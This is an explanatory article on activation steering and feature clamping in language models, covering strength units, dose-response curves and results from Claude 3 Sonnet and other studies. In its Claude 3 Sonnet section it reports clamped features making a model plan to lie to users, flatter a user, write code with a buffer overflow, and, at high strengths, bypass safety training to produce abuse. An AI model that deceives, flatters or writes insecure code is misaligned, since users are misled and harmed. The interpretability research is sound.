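# How language model behaviour changes as steering and feature-clamping strength grows

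## What is turned up in a steering experiment, and in what units?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving its weights and the prompt unchanged. The experimenter picks a direction in the model's internal space and pushes the activations along it by some amount as the model generates text. A small push may have no visible effect, a larger one may change the tone or subject of the answer, and a very large one usually leaves the model repeating a word or fragment. Researchers plot these effects against the steering strength, or coefficient, which different papers define differently.

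### Where the directions come from

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. For each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of twenty tokens gives twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Each vector has a direction and a length.

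Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes as the idea that neural networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in their activation spaces. If this holds for politeness, activations on polite text lie further along some direction than activations on rude text, and moving an activation that way should make the output more polite. The hypothesis is much less definite about how far to move an activation than about which direction to move it in. Doubling the distance might make the output twice as polite, make it more reliably polite, or put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces.

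One way to find a steering direction is to subtract one average activation from another. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) illustrate this with code safety. They run a set of safe prompts and a set of malicious prompts through a model, average each set's activations at one layer, and take the difference v = μ₊ − μ₋, called a contrastive vector. The vector depends on which negative set is subtracted. In a toy alphabet of lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters, their positive set holds strings such as "aab" and "cca". Subtracting upper-case strings gives a vector that runs from upper case to lower case, while subtracting a mixture that includes Greek strings gives a somewhat different vector for the same target. The experimenter doesn't choose the length of v, which is the distance between the two averages.

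The other common source is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Nobody has to name the concepts beforehand. For an activation h the autoencoder produces an approximation

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a dictionary direction (the feature's decoder direction), and fᵢ(h) is a non-negative number measuring how active the feature is. The encoder computes fᵢ(h) as a weighted sum of the entries of h plus a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Training penalises the gap between ĥ and h, and also penalises total feature activity, which keeps nearly all features at zero on any one token. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, and in all three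 fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature's strongest activations are nearly all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also activates on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

### Adding and clamping

The simpler intervention adds the steering vector v, multiplied by a steering coefficient α, to the residual stream at a chosen layer:

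h′ = h + αv

Steering adds the same vector v regardless of what the text is about, and a negative α reverses its direction. With a sparse autoencoder, v is the decoder direction d of one feature.

Clamping fixes the feature's activation at a value c instead. In the procedure of Templeton and colleagues, the experimenter first splits the activation into the autoencoder's approximation and the error that it leaves, e(h) = h − ĥ. The next step replaces one feature's activation f(h) with c and leaves every other feature alone. The error then goes back in unchanged:

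h′ = ĥ + (c − f(h))d + e(h) = h + (c − f(h))d

The error term is substantial. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. Passing ĥ alone to the next layer would therefore disturb the model even if no feature were clamped. With the error added back, clamping moves the activation only along d.

Clamping is also a form of addition, but its coefficient depends on the text. For example, a feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct responds to mentions of the Eiffel Tower, and its highest value on its reference dataset was 4.77. Suppose an experimenter clamps it to 7.5, with a decoder direction of length 1. On a question about tax law, the feature's value f(h) is 0, so clamping adds the full 7.5. On a passage where the feature is already at 4.77, clamping adds only 2.73. If the feature were at 9, clamping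 would subtract 1.5. Addition with α = 7.5 adds 7.5 regardless of the text, so on the passage where the feature is at 4.77, it raises the feature's contribution to the activation to about 12.3.

The difference between clamping and adding a vector matters in practice because a steered model reads its own output. Once it has written a sentence about the tower, that sentence activates the feature even without steering. A clamp then pushes less, while an added vector still pushes by the full amount. At high settings the difference nearly disappears. A clamp at 47.7, ten times the feature's natural maximum, pushes by 47.7 on unrelated text and by 42.9 on text where the feature is already at that maximum.

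Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) also tried a one-sided clamp in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that compares steering methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. This clamp raises the feature to c when it is below c and otherwise leaves it alone. A clamp can also be set to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs, to push the activations backwards along d.

Experiments also differ in which tokens they steer. Templeton and colleagues clamp at every position, including the prompt. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, starts steering where the answer starts, and *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes adding the vector only to the last token at each step of generation. Two experiments can therefore use the same coefficient but alter different amounts of the context.

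### Three units for strength

A coefficient of 10 means little until one knows the length of v and the length of h.

The raw coefficient is the number α as it appears in the code. Differences in the length of the steering vector or the activation can make comparisons of α between papers misleading. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear-related steering in a model that handles images and text, reports contrastive vectors with lengths of 33 to 59 at layers where the activations have lengths of about 244 to 391. If one unit of coefficient means one length of the contrastive vector, it moves the activation by about a seventh of the activation's length. If one unit means one length of the activation, the push is about seven times larger, and the study does not use that scale because it was expected to produce degenerate text. Other researchers rescale the vector first. Wu and colleagues set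 their contrastive vectors to length 1, whereas Raj sets all vectors at a layer to the average length of the vectors for seven behaviours. A coefficient of 2 therefore adds a vector of length 2 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but a vector twice that average length in Raj's.

Even when every steering vector has length 1, the same coefficient can be a stronger or weaker intervention because activations vary in length. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that activation length grows with depth in all the models it examined, at different rates even within one model family. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that it also grows with model size, and notes that unnormalized coefficients are nonetheless the convention. In an extreme case, *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* needed coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a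 Gemma model for the same protocol. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the two autoencoders' different conventions for the length of a decoder direction. That is hard to reconcile with its own formula, which divides out this length so that the added vector's length equals the coefficient α in both models. Unless the code departs from the formula, a difference in activation length seems the better explanation. Under either explanation, the larger coefficients on Gemma don't show that the intervention was stronger.

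Clamping strength is usually given in multiples of the feature's maximum activation. Templeton and colleagues typically tried values from −10 to 10, where 10 means ten times the highest activation that the feature reached on the autoencoder's training data. Wu and colleagues also scale added vectors this way, multiplying a steering factor by the maximum activation. This unit shows how far the steering exceeds the feature's range on ordinary text. But the maximum depends on the text searched, and it can only rise as the sample grows. When Wu and colleagues replaced the maxima listed on Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, with maxima from their own evaluation data, the average steering score fell only slightly, from 0.165 to 0.152 on a scale of 0 to 2. However, they also chose the best factor separately for each concept, which would compensate for much of any rescaling. The unit also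 ignores h, so ten times a small maximum can be a small change at a layer where activations have large norms.

Relative strength brings h back in. It is the length of the added vector divided by the typical length of the activation that receives it:

η = ‖αv‖ / (average ‖h‖)

The double bars denote length, which Raj averages over unsteered activations from a calibration set. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the push separately at each token, on the grounds that one fixed coefficient would be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. It adds α‖h‖ times a vector of length 1, so α is the length of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. The two methods scale the push similarly when a token's activation has ordinary length, but differ when it is unusually long or short. A fraction is also a more natural measure of the downstream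 effect, because a normalization layer rescales the vector before the next computation.

There is some evidence that this unit tracks damage across models. Raj found that a larger η went with a larger loss of ordinary language-modelling quality across 56 interventions in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would be a perfect match in order). But equal fractions may not have equal effects. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports that activations in a model with 2 billion parameters were about 75 long at layer 22 and about 188 long at layer 24, and that steering at layer 24 made the text incoherent. The paper attributes this to the same coefficients pushing about 2.5 times harder at that layer. However, it describes the coefficients as multiplying the activation length. If so, the push was longer in absolute terms but the same as a fraction of the activation,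 and something about late layers other than relative strength would have to explain the incoherence.

The Eiffel Tower feature shows how far the units can diverge. Its maximum activation is 4.77, and activations at layer 15 are about 15 long. The second figure is rough, since it comes from the opening lines of *Moby Dick*. With a decoder direction of length 1, and on text where the feature is silent, so that adding and clamping coincide, the conversions are these:

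| Raw coefficient | Multiple of maximum activation | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| 4.77 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 7.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 23.9 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 47.7 | 10 | 3.2 |

A setting of ten times the maximum, which is ordinary in the work on Claude 3 Sonnet, would here add a vector more than three times as long as the activation. This feature begins to change the model's answers when the added vector is roughly half as long as the activation, which is only about 1.6 times the maximum. Using ten times the maximum on this model would therefore overshoot that point about sixfold. Outsiders cannot work out the relative strengths for Claude 3 Sonnet, because Templeton and colleagues rescaled its activations so that their average squared length equals the number of entries in the residual stream, and Anthropic has not reported the model's size.

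### What counts as a change of regime

A dose-response curve plots some measure of behaviour against steering strength. Most such curves rise or fall somewhere, but a slope alone shows only that the measured behaviour increases or decreases. A regime is a range of strengths over which the model's behaviour stays the same in kind. For example, if a cheerfulness vector makes answers about tax law warmer and adds exclamation marks, the model is still in the same regime. If the model instead starts writing about a birthday party, calls itself a clown, or writes "happy happy happy" to the end of the page, it has entered a different regime, and a cheerfulness score would not reveal the change.

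A reasonable test for a change of regime is whether a description that fits the text at one strength stops fitting at another, in a way that a larger amount of the same property would not explain, and whether this recurs across prompts. On the curves, the change tends to appear as a flat measure starting to move, or as two measures that had risen together separating. The change may be gradual, and the spacing of the tested strengths limits what anyone can say about whether behaviour jumps. Wu and colleagues tried clamping factors of 20, 40, 60 and 100 at the upper end, and a smooth change between two of those would look like a jump.

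The effects an experiment can detect depend on its measure. The most common design for free text uses a second language model as judge. In Wu and colleagues, the judge gives the text a score of 0, 1 or 2 for each of concept inclusion (how well it incorporates the concept), relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero whenever any of them is zero. An unsteered model that answers well but never mentions the concept scores 0 for concept inclusion and 2 for each of the others, so its overall score is 0, although the ordinary average would be 1.33. Averages over prompts can still mislead, because a mean concept score of 1 may come from answers that all mention the concept weakly or from an even split between scores of 2 and 0.

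Experiments with multiple-choice questions take less compute and are more precise, but they reveal almost nothing about which regime the model is in. Raj compares only the probabilities of two prepared answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not, and rescales them to add up to 1, so a model about to produce gibberish still gets a score between 0 and 1. When Raj had the same models write freely, under settings that had passed his capability checks, 12 of 288 matched sets of answers, all from Llama 3.1 8B, contained at least one answer that ran past 4,096 tokens without ending.

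Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Researchers use it to test either how well the steered model predicts ordinary text or how well the unsteered model predicts the steered model's output. The second test gives a higher perplexity both when the steered model changes the subject and when its output becomes incoherent, so it needs to be paired with a measure of repetition, usually the share of three-token sequences that occur more than once. In short answers, a share above about 0.2 tends to mean the text is damaged.

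Benchmark accuracy measures how much steering harms performance on tasks unrelated to its target. It also allows a strict definition of the usable range, the strengths at which the intended effect is visible and the text is still coherent. Raj sets a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on the loss of accuracy. A coefficient qualifies only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy stays within that limit on each of three benchmarks, which cover knowledge, science questions and common sense. The usable range therefore depends on which benchmarks are chosen. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that was not among the three, fell by 10 points on average, although only 14 of the 56 interventions showed a statistically clear drop.

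## What happens as a contrastive vector is added more strongly?

The first experiments with contrastive vectors were demonstrations, and most gave only one coefficient for each example. Later studies tested a range of coefficients on the same vector. As the coefficient increases, the intended effect usually grows and then weakens, while the quality of the text declines. These results show less clearly whether the behaviour also changes in kind.

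### One pair of prompts in GPT-2-XL

In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made each vector from just two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and tested them on the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL. Given "I hate you because", the model without a vector continued with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector added, it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

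Coefficients between 3 and 15 were typical, but the team searched for a suitable layer and coefficient by trial. They also reused several settings unchanged on Llama-13B, a Meta model from 2023:

| Vector | Layer | Coefficient | Effect in GPT-2-XL | Same setting in Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" − "Hate" | 6 | 5 | An insult becomes a declaration of love | Similar effect |
| "Intent to praise" − "Intent to hurt" | 6 | 15 | A threat turns into a compliment | Similar effect |
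| "Anger" − "Calm" | 20 | 10 | The model abuses the reader | No anger |
| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" − "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | Visitors to the tower flock to the Vatican | Visitors still flock to Paris |
| "I NEVER talk about people getting hurt" − "I talk about people getting hurt" | 15 | 4 | The story avoids the injury | The rock still hits the child |

The GPT-2-XL examples are the best of three completions, so they show what steering can do but not how often it does so. The failures in Llama-13B are also hard to interpret because they come from a test at a single coefficient, 10. That may have been too weak for the larger model, or the anger vector may not work there at any strength.

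The effect on next-token probabilities seems to be one of degree. Turner and colleagues ran 500 web documents through the model with and without a vector for weddings, and compared the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came next. The largest gain was for "bride", whose average log-probability rose by 1.62. This multiplies the probability by about 5 (e^1.62), from roughly 1 in 770 to 1 in 150. The probability of "wedding" rose 2.8 times. The largest fall was about 30%, for "Image", and the words that lost probability had no common theme. The vector had a negligible effect on the model's performance on a general-knowledge test in which it fills in the last word of a sentence.

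In free text, a similar vector had a much more visible effect. With a coefficient of only 1, applied at layer 6, more than 90% of completions of "I went up to my friend and said" contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. Each completion was 40 tokens long, so there were many chances for such a word to appear, and once it did, it became part of the input for the tokens that followed. The sampling method probably helped too. It chose each token from only the most likely ones, which together made up 30% of the probability, so a small increase in a word's probability could take it from never appearing to appearing often. A modest change in the probabilities can therefore make the model seem to have switched to a new subject.

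### Coefficients of 4, 100 and 2,000

Turner and colleagues give outputs for one vector at two widely separated coefficients. They subtracted "I do not talk about weddings constantly" from "I talk about weddings constantly" and added the difference at layer 20, using the same prompt about a friend. At a coefficient of 4, the model wrote "I'm going to talk about the wedding in this episode of Wedding Season". At 100, it wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it". The completion at 100 still mentions a wedding twice, so it would score highly on a count of wedding words, but its grammar and even its spacing have broken down. By the test set out earlier, this is a change of regime, because "talks about weddings more" no longer describes the text. Without outputs at coefficients in between, we can't tell whether the breakdown was sudden.

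Even at ordinary settings, a steering vector can be much larger than the activations it is added to. Turner and colleagues found that at layer 20, with a coefficient of 1, their anger vector was about as long as those activations. At the working coefficient of 10, its relative strength (its length divided by the activations' length) was therefore nearly 10. They roughly estimated that, after normalization, about 90% of the activation came from the steering vector and only 10% from the prompt, yet the model still wrote fluent abuse. By comparison, the Eiffel Tower feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct begins to change answers at a relative strength of about 0.5.

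The main reason is probably that the vector changes only two positions near the start of the prompt, since "Anger" and "Calm" are each two tokens long. It affects the rest of the prompt and the model's output only indirectly, through attention to those two positions. Turner and colleagues found that steering later positions had a stronger effect, and that steering the last position of the prompt reliably broke the syntax. A relative strength of 10 on two early tokens is therefore a much milder intervention than the same strength on every token.

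Even with the position fixed, a larger coefficient doesn't always do more damage. The anger vector still produced grammatical sentences at a coefficient of 2,000, although the wedding vector had failed at 100, and the team could not explain the difference. Normalization explains why 2,000 is not much worse than 100 for a given vector, but not why one vector breaks the text and the other doesn't. If the vector is as long as the activation at a coefficient of 1, the team roughly estimates that it makes up 91% of the total at 10, 99% at 100 and 99.95% at 2,000, so raising the coefficient from 100 to 2,000 changes very little after normalization.

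Turner and colleagues also varied how much of the vector they added. A GPT-2-XL activation has 1,600 entries, and they added only the first few hundred entries of a wedding vector, then more, up to all 1,600, at a coefficient of 4. At each step, they generated 100 completions for each of six prompts. The number of wedding words rose fairly smoothly as they added entries, except that for the prompt about a friend, it was higher with 1,120 entries than with the whole vector. They took this as a sign that some entries matter more to the wedding direction than others. The whole vector could also have been too strong for this prompt, since a truncated vector is shorter and this prompt was already the easiest to turn towards weddings. Varying the coefficient and the number of entries together would help separate the two explanations.

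### From two prompts to averaged vectors

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) computed the vector by averaging over many pairs of examples that do and do not show a behaviour, such as factual and invented answers, instead of using a single pair of prompts. They also added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. This makes a long answer easier to steer, but it also renews any disturbance at each token.

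Rimsky and colleagues say that positive and negative coefficients give precise control over the degree of a behaviour. One of their tests, multiple-choice questions put to Meta's Llama 2 Chat, is well suited to measuring degree. But even if the answers shifted smoothly as the coefficient grew, the model's free text could still switch to a different kind of behaviour.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) summarises two studies from 2024 that cast doubt on how far this control extends. Tan and colleagues found that some behaviours did not respond at any layer or strength, and that a few moved in the opposite direction to the one intended. Pres and colleagues evaluated the method more strictly and found weaker effects than earlier reports suggested. If a behaviour moves the wrong way, a larger coefficient may only make the error larger.

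### Fifty behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20

Bas and Novak then tested 50 behaviours by steering layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B over the same range of coefficients, from 1 to 20. The behaviours fall into five groups: personas such as a pirate or a vegan advocate, personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), points of style such as double spacing, and public figures such as Marie Curie. They took their procedure for extracting the vectors from Chen and colleagues (2025), whose work on "persona vectors" looked for directions that control character traits. For each behaviour, Bas and Novak wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage the opposite or a neutral manner, and combined each prompt with 20 questions.

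A second model, GPT-4.1, scored each answer from 0 to 100 on three scales. Trait expression measured how clearly the answer showed the behaviour, using a separate scoring guide for each of the 50 behaviours. Coherence measured whether the answer was fluent and consistent, and relevance measured whether it kept to the question.

As the steering coefficient grew, trait expression rose, peaked at low to moderate values and then fell, a shape that Bas and Novak call an inverted U. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the largest coefficients. For most personas, trait expression trended downward between coefficients of 1 and 20, so most of that range lay beyond the peak. A minority of behaviours, mainly formatting and style, gained from stronger steering.

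The trait score probably falls at large coefficients because the judge can no longer recognise a pirate in broken text, rather than because the trait has weakened or reversed. Suppose that at a moderate coefficient every answer is readable and scores 60 for the trait. At a higher coefficient, 40% of answers are readable and score 90, while the other 60% are fragments that score 10. The average drops from 60 to 42, even though the readable answers have become more pirate-like. The near-zero coherence scores at large coefficients support this explanation. Plotting the trait score for coherent answers alone would test it directly, but the published curves do not show this.

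Some of the exceptions fit the same explanation. The judge can still see double spacing in a text that no longer makes sense, whereas an impression of Marie Curie needs meaningful sentences. But the explanation fits the general pattern better than it fits each behaviour. Double spacing steered well, while capital letters, also a style trait, often scored below what a plain instruction achieved.

Bas and Novak computed each score from the probabilities that the judge, GPT-4.1, gave to different numbers. They treated an item as missing if the judge refused or put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. If the judge failed to give a number more often for gibberish, the averages would have left out the worst answers, and the true decline would be steeper than the curves show.

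It is unclear which behaviours steer best, because Bas and Novak give two conflicting rankings. In their description of the coefficient sweep, personas and points of style reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peak lower and decline earlier. In their comparison with prompting, personality traits average 90.8 under steering and personas only 67.1. Public figures do badly in both accounts, averaging 51.4 under steering against 89.1 when the same model is told whom to imitate. Bas and Novak conclude from the comparison with prompting that steering changes dispositions but cannot supply knowledge. The result for public figures is consistent with this conclusion, but the conflicting rankings make it less secure for the other groups.

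Differences in vector length could also shift the peaks, since the description of the method doesn't mention rescaling the vectors to a common length. If activations at this layer have a length of roughly 15, a vector of length 3 would reach a relative strength of 0.5 at a coefficient of 2.5, and a relative strength of 4 at a coefficient of 20. A vector of length 1 would need a coefficient of 7.5 to reach 0.5. Two behaviours could therefore peak at the same relative strength but at very different coefficients.

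The same problem affects a finding about the amount of data. For the vegan persona, Bas and Novak built vectors from smaller and larger sets of examples and steered with coefficients from 1 to 10. Vectors from small sets worked best at low coefficients, whereas those from large sets kept improving as the coefficient rose and broke down later. They argue that averaging more examples removes noise, and that the model tolerates the cleaner direction at higher strength. But they also report that the difference between the positive and negative averages shrank as the sets grew. A shorter vector needs a larger coefficient to change the activations by the same amount, so the best coefficient would have risen even if the direction had been no cleaner. Noise reduction may still explain why the larger sets gave better results overall, but showing that the model tolerated more steering requires a comparison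 at equal relative strength.

### Invented facts before repetition

Scores alone cannot show how the text changes after the peak. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) both scored and read summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. Invented content is easy to spot in a summary because it can be checked against the source. The summaries came from thirteen models in the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers made vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity from 100 contrasting pairs of texts each, and tried strengths from −5 to 5.

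The four properties respond differently, as the averages for the smallest Llama model on news articles show. A higher readability score here means harder language, and a positive strength should make the language simpler.

| Strength | Topic | Sentiment | Readability | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.02 | −0.55 | 6.69 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 6.52 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.14 | −0.08 | 6.00 | 0.00 |
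| 1 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 4.94 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 5.40 | 0.10 |

Equal steps in strength do not have equal effects. The topic score rises by 0.02 between strengths of 0 and 1 and by 0.09 between 1 and 2, and sentiment also changes more in the second step. At a strength of 1, sentiment averages 0.20 with a reported spread of 0.5, which suggests a mixture of positive and negative summaries. At 2, it averages 0.79 with a spread of only 0.1, so nearly all the summaries are strongly positive. The average therefore rises partly because more of the summaries are positive, not just because each one is warmer in tone.

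Readability improves up to a strength of 1 and then partly reverses, while the spread of scores doubles from 2.8 to 5.7. Damage to the text is a better explanation for this than stronger steering making some summaries complicated again. In a related test that combined steering with a prompt on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, readability measures gave conflicting results about the text's complexity at strengths above 2. Braun and colleagues attribute the conflict to degraded text. Readability formulas are fitted to ordinary prose, so their scores have no clear meaning for a page of repeated words.

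In a larger model, Llama 8B, the topic score rose up to a strength of 2 but had fallen at 5, where the text had degraded. Bas and Novak saw the same rise and fall with a different model size, task and measure. But Braun and colleagues tested no strength between 2 and 5, so the peak could lie anywhere in that range, and the fall could be gradual or abrupt.

At high strengths, the models first invented facts that suited the direction of steering. A model steered towards positive sentiment, for example, might report good news that the article does not contain. At still higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the direction. The invented facts are the more interesting change because a sentiment score would not detect them. The summary is still fluent and may be more positive than ever, but it no longer describes the article accurately. Sentiment vectors led models to invent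 facts much more often than readability vectors did, presumably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing what happened, but has to change what happened to describe a disaster cheerfully.

"A more positive summary" stops being an accurate description of the output before the text breaks down, which is better evidence of a change in kind than a bend in a curve. However, the stages come from reading examples, and the strength at which each begins was not measured. Braun and colleagues found that damage became substantial in all the models at strengths beyond 2 in either direction, and that larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths that badly damaged smaller ones.

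In Llama 8B, steering towards toxicity significantly reduced the quality of summaries at strengths above 1, but did not make them toxic until the strength reached 2. Even then, the toxic words often came in incoherent loops. This vector therefore has no usable range on its own. Braun and colleagues suggest that safety training suppresses toxicity until steering moves the activations so far from their normal range that the training no longer applies. If so, the sudden appearance of toxicity reflects when that training fails more than how toxicity varies along the vector.

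Changing the prompt can move these thresholds. When Braun and colleagues steered Llama 3B and also prompted it for toxic language, it produced toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown of the text. In a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, a steering strength of 0.5 with a suitable prompt shifted sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. The vector and its length were the same in both cases, so the strength at which behaviour changes depends on what the prompt has already made likely, as well as on the vector's direction and length.

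## What happened when features in Claude 3 Sonnet were clamped harder?

Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024 and published its steering experiments on the model that May. The model is long out of date, but much of the later work on clamping builds on these experiments. Anthropic steered the model with single features from a sparse autoencoder instead of contrastive vectors, and expressed strength in multiples of each feature's maximum activation.

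Templeton and colleagues used clamping to check their interpretations of the features. If a feature responds to text about bridges, holding it at a high value should make the model write about bridges. One clear example is enough for this check, which is probably why they report most features at only one clamping strength.

### From 2 to 100 times the maximum

| Clamp, in multiples of the maximum | Feature | What the model did |
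|---|---|---|
| −2 | Dialogue and assistants | Dropped its assistant persona and answered questions more like a person |
| 2 | Inner conflict | Admitted that it could not forget a word |
| 5 | Transit infrastructure | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have |
| 5 | Sycophantic praise | Lavished praise on a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| 5 | Unsafe code | Wrote code with a security flaw |
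| 5 | Secrecy | Planned, while reasoning on a scratchpad, to lie to the user |
| 10 | Golden Gate Bridge | Identified itself as the bridge |
| 20 | Hatred and slurs | Alternated between racist abuse and reproaching itself for it |
| About ±100 | Features in general | Typically wrote nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely |

The examples in the table come from different features and prompts, so they don't show how any one feature's effect changes with clamping strength. From top to bottom, the model appears to progress from mentioning a subject to taking on a new identity and then breaking down. But the transit feature might also have changed the model's identity at 10, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature might have done so at 5.

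The prompt for the bridge example made a change of identity easy to see because it asked the model about itself, which a request for computer code does not do. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the question was "what is your physical form?" The unsteered model replied that it had none because it was an AI model, whereas the steered model replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

The assistant feature doesn't fit the progression. Clamping it to −2 changed who seemed to be speaking, whereas clamping the transit feature to 5 only added a bridge to the answer. This is probably because the assistant feature already concerns the model's persona, so a fairly weak clamp can change that persona.

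Effects at the same multiple differ greatly in seriousness. An out-of-place mention of a bridge does little harm. With the unsafe-code feature clamped to 5 times its maximum, however, the model wrote code with a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of the memory it has reserved. The code measured a piece of text with a function that leaves out the invisible character marking its end, then copied the text with a function that includes it, so the reserved space was one byte too short. The code also failed to release memory it had finished with. The unsteered model made neither mistake.

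Steering could also make an answer more accurate. When asked to forget a word, the unsteered model claimed that it had, although a transformer cannot delete a word from its context. Templeton and colleagues looked at the features active just before this reply and found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it to 2, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

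The example at 20 is harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues found it unnerving, both because of the abuse and because the self-criticism suggested some kind of internal conflict. A simpler explanation is that the feature makes the model write abuse, and safety training then leads it to condemn the abuse already in its context. If so, a stronger clamp might end the alternation by overriding that training, but the paper gives no outputs at nearby strengths that would test this. The published fragments are still grammatical at 20, so the output for this feature must collapse into nonsense only at a higher strength.

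Clamping a feature to a negative value can also have a specific effect. One feature responds to many kinds of mistakes in code, from misspelt variable names to division by zero. With a large positive clamp, the model invented an error message for correct code. With a large negative clamp, it was given faulty code and predicted the result the code would have produced without the fault. When the team added a marker for a new line of code to the end of the prompt, the negative clamp made the model rewrite the code correctly. They describe this last result as sensitive to the details of the prompt, but it still suggests that a feature's direction can have a sensible meaning below zero, the value at which the feature is inactive.

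### Why natural values were usually too weak

Templeton and colleagues report that they typically needed to clamp features to values outside the range observed in the training data to get interesting results. This is surprising because they clamped the feature at every token. In ordinary text a feature reaches its maximum only at its strongest examples, so even clamping it at 1 times that maximum activates it more than a normal passage does.

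They suspect that the clamp is too weak because it moves one feature without its usual companions. In the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", for example, the five features most active on the last word respond to:

- the Golden Gate Bridge itself;
- the word "bridge" in several languages;
- words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate";
- the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges;
- the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

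Clamping raises only the first of these.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could make large values necessary. Suppose all five features are active at 1, and each feature's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a shared direction for famous bridges. Together, they move the activation by 2.5 along the shared direction. A single feature would need a value of 5 to move it as far, but whatever is specific to that feature would then also be at five times its natural level, a combination that ordinary text doesn't produce. On this account, the large clamp makes up for the missing features but also distorts the activation. Raising all five features together to natural values would test this directly, but the paper does not report such a test.

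Another possible reason is shrinkage. The penalty on feature activity during training makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate how active its features are, so the recorded maximum would be lower than the true one. Templeton and colleagues list shrinkage as a limitation but do not connect it with steering, and it probably cannot explain the whole effect. If every feature shrank by the same proportion and there were no other errors, an autoencoder that explained 65% of the variance would record features at about 41% of their true size. A feature's true maximum would then be about 2.4 times its recorded maximum, well short of 5 or 10 times.

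Clamping features compared well with steering by contrastive vectors in a small test. Templeton and colleagues took seven concepts for which feature steering had worked and made a contrastive vector for each from the few example texts that had helped them find the feature. They then tuned each vector's coefficient by hand to within 0.1, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output became nonsense. The vectors for gender bias and agreement worked about as well as the features. For the other five concepts, including secrecy, sycophancy and code errors, they found no coefficient that had a useful effect without producing nonsense.

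This suggests that some directions have no usable range of coefficients. The comparison favours the features, though, because the team chose concepts for which features had already worked and built the contrastive vectors from very little data. They acknowledge that vectors made from more examples might work as well or better.

### The public demonstration

On 23 May 2024, two days after the paper appeared, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up for 24 hours. According to the announcement, Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), most answers would mention the bridge even when it was irrelevant. If a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. It would probably also say that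 it looked like the bridge.

In *Golden Gate Claude*, a user named Willison asked for names for a pet pelican. The first suggestion was "Golden Gate", with the explanation that it would suit the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables". A recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels included pouring warm chocolate over a "bridge/brick combination" and letting it dry, after which pedestrians could still walk along the bridge.

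The recipe shows a new subject replacing the original one while the form of the answer stays the same. It still has grammatical sentences and steps for pouring and drying, but the object under the chocolate is now a bridge. A judge would probably score it high for concept inclusion and fluency and low for relevance. Such examples don't show how often this happened, since people tend to share the funniest answers.

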